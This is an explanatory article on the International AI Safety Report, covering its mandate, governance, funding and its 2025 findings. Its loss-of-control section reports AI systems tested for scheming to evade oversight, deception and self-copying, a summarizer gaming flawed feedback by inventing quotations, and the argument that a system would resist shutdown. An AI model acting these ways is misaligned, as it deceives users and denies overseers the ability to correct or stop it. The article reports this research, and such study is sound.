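# The International AI Safety Report, 2025 to 2026

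## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what was it asked to do?

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of what general-purpose artificial intelligence can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and governments and international organizations nominate a panel to comment on the drafts. The United Kingdom commissioned the work in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

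The writers review existing research rather than run experiments. They set out what the research supports, where experts disagree and where evidence is missing. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio wrote that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

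### The commission of November 2023

The Bletchley summit produced two texts. On 1 November, the governments present agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They promised to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier AI" and to maintain it as the technology advanced. They used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best then in existence, and for some specialized systems that could cause harm.

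The Declaration does not mention a report. Britain, as chair of the summit, announced one a day later in a one-page statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a report on what frontier AI could do and what dangers it posed, which was to be "international, independent and inclusive". This was a fairly light promise, since the countries did not agree to fund, write or act on the report. Britain picked Bengio as Chair and offered the staff.

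The statement lists the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States, China, India, France, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Rwanda. Later British documents refer to 30 nations because New Zealand, which was not on the list, nominated a panel member in time for the first publication and joined the Declaration in October 2024.

The statement did not define "international, independent and inclusive", so the terms have to be interpreted from the accompanying arrangements. "International" is the easiest, since the countries at the summit and other partners would each have a representative on an advisory panel. "Inclusive" seems to have meant a varied group of academics. There was very little on independence, and nothing about who would have the final decision if a government disliked a finding. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of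 principles and procedures published on 1 February 2024, let the Chair decide the scope, the writers and the final wording. Panel members who still disagreed could have their objections printed. This independence covered the report's content, but not its funding or secretariat.

Bengio's team was asked to summarize the best existing research and identify priorities for new research, within a "narrowly defined scope", and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The results would "help to inform both international and domestic policy making". The UK government also said the report should inform and complement the work of the United Nations (particularly its AI advisory body), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Global Partnership on AI.

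Neither the statement nor the principles of February 2024 settled whether there would be one report or a series. The statement refers to a single "Report" with a single deadline, the next AI Safety Summit. But it gives the purpose as "to sustain that understanding as capabilities continue to increase", and one document cannot do that for long in a field that changes every few months. The principles provided for a first report in two instalments, both due in 2024, and asked the secretariat only to "explore options for delivering reports beyond 2024". When the full version appeared in January 2025, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that the scope of "potential future reports" was still undecided.

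The matter was settled in practice, without a new declaration. In early 2025, the UK government's web page for the full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), announced that Britain had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the project found a long-term international home. Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described a "series" dating from the aftermath of Bletchley. In 2023, however, governments had agreed to one report with an open-ended purpose, and the series grew out of that purpose.

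### From "State of the Science" to International AI Safety Report

The project has had four names. It began as the "State of the Science" Report. On 1 February 2024, the UK government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. By May it was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and in January 2025 the cover used the present title, International AI Safety Report, with the previous name as a subtitle. The secretariat's email address, printed in the 2026 edition, still uses the original name.

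None of this changed the task, but it made the word "safety" more prominent in the project just as the summits were dropping it from their names. The meeting at Bletchley was an AI Safety Summit, while France later hosted an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

### The Interim Report and what followed

Bengio's team had about six months to produce the first version. The UK government released it on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit, and its press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, presented the report as a single source of information for policymakers worldwide. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) credited 75 experts, including panel members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. He acknowledged that the work was rushed. The team had taken no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, and had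 consulted very few civil society groups. He asked both to send evidence for the next version, and wanted it to cover AI's environmental impact and the unequal spread of its benefits around the world more fully.

The experts' "shared understanding" was limited. Some thought AI progress was by far most likely to slow, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They also had no consensus on the likelihood of large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism or humanity losing control of AI systems. The text states more firmly that no existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee that an advanced system was safe, and that researchers had only very limited means of explaining why a model produced a particular output.

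The report printed objections from only one of the panel's 32 members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The lack of other dissent may reflect broad agreement, or there may have been little to dispute, since Bengio acknowledged that in many cases the text put forward no confident view.

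The full edition of January 2025 built on this draft. Later that year the team added Key Updates, short reports published between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that they were added because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

| Publication | Date | Coverage | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
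| Interim Report | 17 May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | The same, in full | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk | None |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management | None |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Capabilities, "emerging risks" and risk management | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

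The second instalment was originally due in the last quarter of 2024 and came out a few weeks late. Each of the three longer publications still came out before the summit it was meant for.

### The technology under review

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and generating computer code. Narrow AI does one thing or a few similar things, like playing chess. General-purpose AI includes more than chatbots. For example, a model that predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecules counts, because scientists can adapt it to many different problems in biology. A system can be general-purpose with far less ability than "artificial general intelligence", a term for a possible future system that would match or surpass people at nearly all mental work.

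This scope is slightly narrower than what governments asked for at Bletchley, because their definition of frontier AI also included some dangerous narrow systems. Bengio attributed the restriction to lack of time in the Interim Report, and later editions kept it.

A model is also distinct from a system. The model is the trained mathematical core of a system, which is the product people use and includes an interface, filters and other software. For instance, ChatGPT is a system that has used the model GPT-4o.

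An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works through a plan using tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer. It might search for information, write a program, run it, find an error and try again. Developers call the software that connects the model to its tools "scaffolding". Agents matter for safety because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does damage.

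AI models use computing power, or "compute", at two points, the first of which is training. In the main stage, developers show a model enormous amounts of data and have it make predictions. It might receive the first 500 words of an encyclopedia article and have to predict the 501st. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's internal numbers, called "weights", and the predictions improve over billions of examples. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The 2025 Report estimates that this stage uses roughly ten billion times more compute than the most advanced training runs of 2010.

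The second point is inference, which happens each time somebody puts a question to the finished model. For about a decade, most progress came from bigger training runs. More recently, developers have also made large gains by training models to work through a problem in written steps, called a "chain of thought", and by letting them use more compute on each answer. The 2026 Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "a sugar cube" and justified it. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answered "a coffee bean".

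This makes AI harder to assess. When ability depended mostly on training, a test at release gave a reasonable idea of how good a model was. Now the result depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for, and the same model may score higher next month with better scaffolding and a larger budget.

### No policy recommendations

The rule against recommendations comes from the original statement, and the UK government repeated it in the principles, which said reports were to be "neutral on policy issues". Every full edition has kept a version of it. The International AI Safety Report describes which safeguards exist, how well they work and where the evidence is limited, but it does not recommend that a government pass a law or a company stop a project.

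The 2025 Report makes no policy recommendations, which made it much easier for governments as different as those of the United States, China and Saudi Arabia to put their names to it. The drawback is that a reader can accept the whole text and do nothing. The Report's neutrality is also limited, because choosing which risks to cover steers attention even without a recommendation.

### Mandate, backing and influence

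Three tests determine whether the Report has succeeded, all based on the wording of 2023 and the arrangements that developed from it.

The mandate was to build and sustain a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The Report fulfils it if independent scientists keep publishing current reviews of the evidence in time for governments to use them, and leave the policy choices to those governments. It fails if editions stop, if they describe long-outdated systems, or if officials can remove findings they dislike. It would also fail if it shifted from risk to a more welcome subject, such as how to speed up adoption, or dropped a serious frontier risk because that risk had become politically inconvenient. Covering fewer risks is not a failure in itself, since the statement asked for a narrow scope.

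A government backs the report if it nominates a panel member and is named in a published edition. This standard is easy to meet and doesn't require agreement with the text, since each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. The baseline is the 2025 Report, which had the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. To pass, the report must keep most of these backers, including the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models. Losing either country would be a partial failure, even if all the other backers stayed, and losing most of the backers would be a complete failure. A vacant seat alone is weak evidence that a government has withdrawn. The UK government's July 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel membership listed Australia as "awaiting nomination", but Australia was back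 in the 2026 Report.

Influence is the hardest of the three to measure, because the Report makes no recommendations whose adoption could be counted. The commission asked only that the reports inform policy. Praise in speeches or a slot on a summit program is weak evidence that they do. Evidence is stronger when a law, a standard or a company's safety rules rely on the Report for a particular fact or definition. It is strongest when decision-makers can show that they would have decided differently without the Report. The Report fails this test if governments continue to welcome each edition but make their decisions on other grounds.

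## Who writes the report, and how much control do governments have?

Independent experts draft the International AI Safety Report, and the Chair has the final say on the text. Governments can comment on it but cannot rewrite it. Britain has more leverage than other countries because it appoints the Chair and pays for the work.

### From commission to publication

Planning for the 2026 Report began in February 2025, just after the previous edition came out. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had been lead writer and scientific lead of the 2025 Report, advised Bengio on this phase until July. *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice published in April by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and states that the Secretary of State had agreed to keep him on for another 12 months. His duties were to settle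 the scope, choose the writers and senior advisers, manage the drafting, convene the Expert Advisory Panel, and promote the finished report to policymakers and the media.

The department then hired Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded, to find, employ and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders. The contract was due to start on 3 June 2025, and the report came out eight months later.

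Thirty-three people wrote the report under Bengio. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other authors, mostly from universities and think tanks. None of them listed an AI developer as an employer.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the acknowledgements name about 70 "informal reviewers" who probably did much of this reading. The team then sent a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, companies and civil society groups. The 24 Senior Advisers are prominent researchers such as the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Afterwards the writers and the Chair went through the comments and acted on those they thought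 appropriate.

Of the 96 experts behind the 2025 Report, governments and international organizations nominated only the 33 panel members, and governments did not choose the writers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) mistakenly describes all 96 as government nominees.

The 2026 Report opens with forewords by Bengio; Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister; and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the next summit. The ministers' forewords differ in emphasis from the text. Narayan stresses trust, adoption and prosperity, while Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although the edition has no chapter on it.

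### Who can change the text

The UK government's principles of February 2024 also set out how to settle disputes. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and the secretariat collects its comments. When members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept, and if they fail, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final draft, and any remaining objections can go into a footnote or an appendix.

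A government can record its disagreement through its nominee, but it cannot remove a finding. Companies and civil society groups have no right to a printed dissent.

| Role | Number in the 2026 Report | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Final say on scope, writers and wording |
| Writing team | 33 | Drafts the text and, with the Chair, decides which comments to accept |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of over 30 countries and organizations | Comments, with a right to printed dissent |
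| Senior Advisers | 24 | Comments and advice |
| Companies | 18 | Comments |
| Civil society groups | 30 | Comments |
| Secretariat | 14 | Collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits and advises the Chair |

The principles give the final say to the Chair alone, but both full editions state that the Chair and the writers together had full discretion over the content. It is unclear what would happen if most of the writers disagreed with the Chair.

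On a strict reading, the detailed rules have also expired, because they apply only to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. The government intended to review them before any further edition. In July 2025 it updated the page explaining how the panel advises Bengio, but the only change it logged was to the list of members. The 2026 team seems to have carried on under the old rules, though it added a line stating that the panel gave "technical feedback only". This protects the writers from political demands and makes it easier for a government to stay involved without appearing to agree with the report.

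Technical and political feedback are harder to separate in practice, because many of the panel members are officials. More than half of Bengio's advisers on the July 2025 list worked for governments or intergovernmental bodies. China nominated an academic, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while France sent its national coordinator for AI. The British member, Chris Johnson, was chief scientific adviser in the department that funds the Report. An official could easily present a political worry as a request for better evidence. The principles do not require anyone to publish the comments, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

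### Money, copyright and the secretariat

Three British contracts for the Report total just under £1 million. In August 2024, the UK government awarded Mila £200,000 for the Interim Report, which had already come out, and the full edition that followed. The contract for the 2026 Report was worth £720,000, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A translation firm, Acolad, received another £62,820, according to a separate notice (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025).

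Mila faced no competition for either of its contracts. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology justified this by arguing that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, and that hiring them through his institute created a direct link. The arrangement keeps the writers at a distance from British ministers, but it makes them more dependent on Bengio, who picks them as Chair and whose institute pays them.

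The contracts do not cover the salaries of the civil servants in the secretariat. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, so the larger Mila contract equals about 1% of that. Nine of the institute's staff and five people from Mila worked on the 2026 Report, compared with eight and two on the previous edition.

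The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the secretariat's job as "operational support". Under the principles, the secretariat also advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suit policymakers. Governments were stricter with the UN Scientific Panel, a separate body of 40 experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they wanted the UN itself to handle only the panel's administration and logistics.

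The British Crown owns the copyright to the Report, but Britain publishes it under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate or adapt it as long as they credit the source.

### The comparison with the IPCC

When the UK government announced the principles, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The principles did not adopt the IPCC's best-known procedure, government approval.

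The IPCC's 195 member governments approve the outline of each report and nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among the nominees. Experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then meet the lead authors, usually for a week or more, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept those chapters as a whole and do not edit them in the meeting.

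The IPCC's process is slow. Its last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and the volume on physical science received more than 78,000 review comments. AI moves too fast for that, since eight years before the 2026 Report, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. The Chair's authority allows the Report to cover new developments within weeks. After writing for the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a signed note about them before publication in January.

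Line-by-line approval can also make a report less candid. In 2014, governments cut material from the IPCC's summary on reducing emissions that grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. Under the AI Report's rules, a government that objected to such material could only add a footnote.

Government approval benefits the IPCC because a diplomat at the climate talks cannot easily dispute a sentence that their own government has approved. The AI Report's disclaimer, by contrast, lets any government distance itself from the findings. But approval doesn't guarantee continued support. The United States had approved IPCC summaries for decades when President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the organization in January 2026.

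Some critics argue that the IPCC's search for consensus has led it to understate risk. In *Comparing Climate Projections to Observations up to 2011* (2012), Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found that sea level had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimate was 2. But they also found that the IPCC's temperature projections had been about right.

It is also doubtful that governments were to blame for the sea-level figures. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists themselves lean towards "the side of least drama", because they value restraint and fear being embarrassed by a false alarm more than by a cautious estimate. If this is right, the AI Report could understate risk too, even though no government approves its text. Its writers also have to agree on a joint text, and they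 depend on published evidence that lags behind the technology. Bengio's note on o3 contains a small example of expert caution. He acknowledged that he and many others had until recently thought a test out of reach on which the model then made a breakthrough.

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by researchers at Oxford, suggested a design between the two, with a council of 40 states alongside a committee of experts who have no direct ties to industry or government. The longer version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have the council review the annual report and add footnotes. A footnote from the whole council would probably carry more weight than one from a single nominee, but it would take longer to negotiate.

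### Dependence on one government

Britain appoints the Chair, funds the writers, hosts the secretariat, owns the copyright and has a seat on the panel. A British minister could weaken the Report without editing it, by letting Bengio's appointment and Mila's contract lapse. Bengio's 2025 extension lasted 12 months, and Mila's contract covered a single edition.

Britain has so far been a steady sponsor. It kept funding the project after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, and the next contract with Mila was more than three times as large. The Report is cheap by the standards of government research, so another country or a foundation could afford to take over if Britain stopped paying. The licence would let a new host build on the existing text.

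Finding a host that other governments accept would be harder than finding the money. Britain had offered to run the secretariat only until such a host was found. In the UK government's press release for the 2025 Report, France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, called for the work to continue long term. The secretariat was still at the AI Security Institute when the 2026 Report came out. The IPCC is better protected against losing one government's support because many governments pay into its trust fund. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, others increased their payments.

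A sponsor might also influence what the Report covers. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2026 Report then dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The timing is weak evidence of pressure. Bengio and colleagues attribute the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN Scientific Panel, and under the rules, Bengio decides the scope.

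### Companies that review drafts about themselves

The Interim Report had no input from companies, but 14 companies reviewed the 2025 Report and 18 reviewed the 2026 Report. The 2026 reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and, for the first time, OpenAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 Report but is not listed as a reviewer of the 2026 Report.

There is a good case for asking companies to review the report, because they know things about their models and safeguards that outsiders do not and can catch factual mistakes before publication. They have no vote. The team also seems to let company employees review the report but not hold more senior roles, since the 2025 list of contributors specifies that Pascale Fung was a Senior Adviser before she took a job at Meta. Governments can nominate whomever they like to the panel, however, and Japan chose Hiroaki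 Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony.

The official assurances overstate the report's independence, however. On its page for the 2025 Report by Bengio and colleagues, the UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". On the same page, it described the input from industry leaders as valuable and noted that the writers included feedback where needed, so it would be more accurate to say that companies influenced the content but did not control it.

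Because the AI Report's review comments aren't public, outsiders can't measure that influence or check whether a developer got a passage on its own safeguards softened. The IPCC publishes review comments along with its authors' replies, so readers can check whether an oil-producing state asked for a change and how the authors responded.

Civil society groups provide some balance, as they outnumbered companies by 30 to 18 in 2026. But at least five of them, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, employed members of the writing team. Another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

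Companies probably influence the Report more through the evidence they produce than through their comments on drafts. The 2026 Report draws on AI companies' security analyses for its finding that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. Its account of growing concern about biological weapons is based partly on tests that developers ran before releasing their models. If Bengio excluded companies from the review again, the writers would still depend on what those companies choose to test and publish.

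### The Chair's campaigning

Bengio publicly takes strong positions on the subject he reviews, although the Report itself is not allowed to. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he accused the leading AI companies of having no convincing technical solutions to risks that they themselves call catastrophic. Two weeks later, in *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to consider quitting, writing that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, then reported on an open letter that Bengio had signed.

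Bengio also has an institutional interest. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it and that he has a plan to secure billions more. In a talk to staff, he said that LawZero and groups like it lacked "time, and people like you". LawZero can attract money and recruits more easily if people believe that existing safeguards are inadequate, and the Report assesses those safeguards. Canada and Germany also nominate members of the panel. Bengio also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board and has a second post at the UN.

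His defenders can point out that all of this was public. Before Britain appointed him in November 2023, Bengio had signed a public call for a pause in training the most powerful models and a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. The 2026 Report lists LawZero next to his name. His speech, article and letter came months after that edition, so they cannot have changed it.

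He also chose colleagues who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor helped write both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan was a Senior Adviser. They are known for arguing that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, and that much of the talk about superintelligence is misguided. Their inclusion suggests that the Chair did not want an alarmist text.

These are fair points, and there is no public evidence that Bengio has tilted a finding. But he has the final say on the wording, and the drafts and comments are not public, so a sceptic has little to go on besides his reputation and his colleagues'. This matters more after the autumn of 2026, because a company or government that dislikes a finding in the next edition can now dismiss it as the view of someone who asked engineers to resign.

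The IPCC had a similar problem. Critics accused Rajendra Pachauri, its chair from 2002 to 2015, of conflicts of interest and of advocating policies. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, recommended that the IPCC adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and guidelines to keep its spokespeople from going beyond its reports. The IPCC adopted such a policy the following year. According to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, IPCC experts now make confidential disclosures to a standing committee. The European Medicines Agency goes further by publishing its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

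The AI Report's principles call for transparency about contributors' interests, but they set up no procedure for declaring them. The contributor list in the 2026 Report gives affiliations but not shareholdings, grants or consulting work. Publishing declarations would be easy and would not slow the writing, but an active campaigner would still have the final say over the text, which the chair of the IPCC has never had.

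## What did the January 2025 report find?

The 2025 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, came out 12 days before the Paris summit and ran to 229 pages, excluding references. It had 96 contributors, which the British government's page for the report rounds up to 100. Its three questions were what AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques there are for reducing those risks.

The report's experts agreed fairly well on what AI could do at the time, but much less on how it would develop. They wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", and in many cases, as in the Interim Report, they had no confident view. The report's sponsors made it sound more settled than it was. Mila called it a "global handbook on AI safety", and Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, described "significant progress made towards an international consensus" in a letter to the chair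 of the House of Commons science committee.

Bengio's team considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. They accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for it, but looked for clear methods, fair treatment of objections and influence among scientists. Several of the report's most striking numbers came from AI companies' reports on their own models.

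### Capabilities

Most of the experts agreed that general-purpose AI could converse fluently in many languages, help programmers, make images that were hard to tell from photographs, and solve textbook science problems up to graduate level. Most also agreed that it could not use a robot to do useful housework, consistently avoid false statements, or independently complete a programming or research project lasting several days.

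The biggest recent gains were in science and programming. GPQA Diamond is a test of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a PhD in the subject get wrong even with internet access. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024. Four months later o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 70%, about the same as experts with the relevant PhD.

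The January 2025 report warned against treating test scores as a measure of usefulness. When researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%. Some models had seen the answers to a test during training. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but it ranked much lower against people who had passed at their first attempt. Some lawyers who relied on it without checking its work faced professional consequences.

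AI agents' performance depended heavily on the length of the task. On a set of 77 computer tasks, the best systems succeeded nearly 40% of the time, about as often as people who had 30 minutes for each. On problems in AI research engineering, agents beat human experts when both had two hours or less, but lost to them when both had eight hours or more.

The January 2025 report concluded that future progress could be "slow, rapid, or extremely rapid". Each year, developers had been using about four times as much compute and 2.5 times as much data to train their leading models, while better algorithms tripled the efficiency of training. If this continued, the largest models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and those of 2030 about 10,000 times as much. The report considered this technically feasible. The biggest training runs of 2030 would need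 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and one company had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. Human-written text was a tighter constraint, since developers might use up the internet's supply by 2030.

The experts disagreed about how much all this compute would improve the models. Optimists pointed to "scaling laws", the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance at tasks like predicting the next word. These had held while training compute grew by factors of a million or more. But they are observed patterns, not laws of nature, and nobody can tell from better next-word prediction when a particular skill will appear. Sceptics argued that the models relied partly on memorized patterns, and that more compute alone would not give them the common sense and understanding of cause and effect they lacked.

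The report did not put probabilities on the three speeds. This fairly represented the disagreement, but it gave governments little to plan with, and almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

### Three classes of risk

The 2025 Report covered 13 risks in three classes. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Malfunctions are harms that no user intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI more than from what any single model can do. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for risks from especially powerful models.

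Each class of risk mixed present harms with possible future ones. The writers treated scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations as well established. They wrote that evidence was "gradually emerging" for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought these harms were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

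### Cyberattacks

The January 2025 report stated with confidence that AI was getting better at hacking. In a challenge organized by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems had to find security flaws in real open-source software. OpenAI's o1 found 79% of them without help, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. Google's Big Sleep system discovered an unknown flaw in the widely used software SQLite, and in this case the discovery led to a repair rather than an attack.

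Breaking into a network is harder for an AI system than finding a flaw in code it can read. The attacker has to explore an unfamiliar target, find a way in and adapt, and a single wrong character can ruin the attempt. In one set of hacking exercises, unguided models solved none of the problems that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had carried out a real intrusion by itself. Hackers working for governments were using AI for simpler tasks, such as translating technical papers, studying known flaws and fixing their scripts.

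The January 2025 International AI Safety Report took no position on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Both use the same skill to find flaws. According to the report, attackers would gain the advantage only if AI automated a form of attack but not the defence against it, or if defenders could not get equally good tools. Some defenders could plausibly lack such tools, since hospitals have small security budgets and old equipment, and power companies are cautious about installing anything new. Nobody has checked much of the old code still in use with advanced AI, and repairs take time even after somebody finds a flaw.

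The test results could overstate or understate the models' abilities. Their training data may have included the exercises or published solutions to them, which would inflate the scores. But the scores usually left out near misses that a person with moderate experience could have turned into a successful attack.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on biological weapons had changed a lot since the Interim Report. Earlier studies had found that language models did not help people plan an attack significantly more than the internet did. But when OpenAI tested o1, evaluators preferred its plans to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time, and its plans included details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats and raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium".

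Even with a good plan, someone building a weapon needs materials and skilled laboratory work, and then has to produce the agent in quantity and spread it. Some government weapons programmes had failed at those last two steps. OpenAI's evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD-level experts 80% of the time, but its instructions sometimes left out crucial safety information, such as the fact that an experiment would produce an explosive substance partway through.

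The biggest gap in the evidence concerned novices. Much of the worry about chatbots is that they could give dangerous abilities to people without training, but OpenAI had not assessed how useful o1 was to them, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help. o1 correctly answered 80% of questions about releasing a biological weapon, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave no details of the test, so it was unclear how well the test reflected the practical difficulties.

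Models trained on biological data raised a different problem, because their useful and dangerous outputs are often the same. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, helped raise the accuracy of predictions about how proteins bind to small molecules from 42% to 90%. Small molecules include both medicines and chemical weapons, and a content filter cannot easily separate the two. Some defences could be updated to handle AI-designed threats. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and researchers found that some of this software missed many sequences that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, it could catch about 97% of them.

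Overall, the report described the effect on real weapons as unclear, because governments keep much of the evidence secret and treaties and safety concerns restrict the experiments that would settle the question. Even so, its writers thought the speed of improvement was making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future.

### Loss of control

The January 2025 report defined loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The writers agreed that no existing system was capable of this, but they disagreed about the next several years more than about almost any other subject. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because the consequences could include human extinction.

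People could lose control of AI systems even if the systems never resisted, by handing over important decisions and no longer checking them. Most research concerns the more dramatic case, in which a system actively undermines human control. Unless somebody deliberately instructed it to do so, a system would need both the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them against the wishes of its developers and users, which researchers call "misalignment".

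The January 2025 report listed ten abilities that might help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, hacking, copying itself and recognizing the situation it is in. OpenAI had tested o1 for all ten or paid others to do so. One outside group reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading human oversight. The report called overall progress in these abilities modest. It could not rule out that AI would become able to undermine human control within several years if development was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely if development was slower.

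Misalignment already existed in mild forms, and researchers partly understood its causes. One cause is flawed feedback. In an experiment, people with little time rated a system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations. Another cause is learning the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

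There was also a theoretical argument for expecting worse. Almost any goal is harder to achieve if somebody can interfere. For example, a machine built only to fetch coffee would be more likely to succeed if nobody could switch it off. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to avoid oversight.

The writers saw serious weaknesses in this argument. Some of the mathematical models behind it falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. They also rely on the idea that AI systems have "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe in today's models. The experimental evidence was mixed. Human feedback had made models much less likely to produce offensive text, but more capable models were sometimes better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback.

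### Jobs

The January 2025 report said that general-purpose AI was likely to change many jobs and displace some workers, but that it was unclear how many or how soon. It cited an estimate that AI at the time could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Affected workers might lose their jobs, but they might also become more productive and earn more, so the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment.

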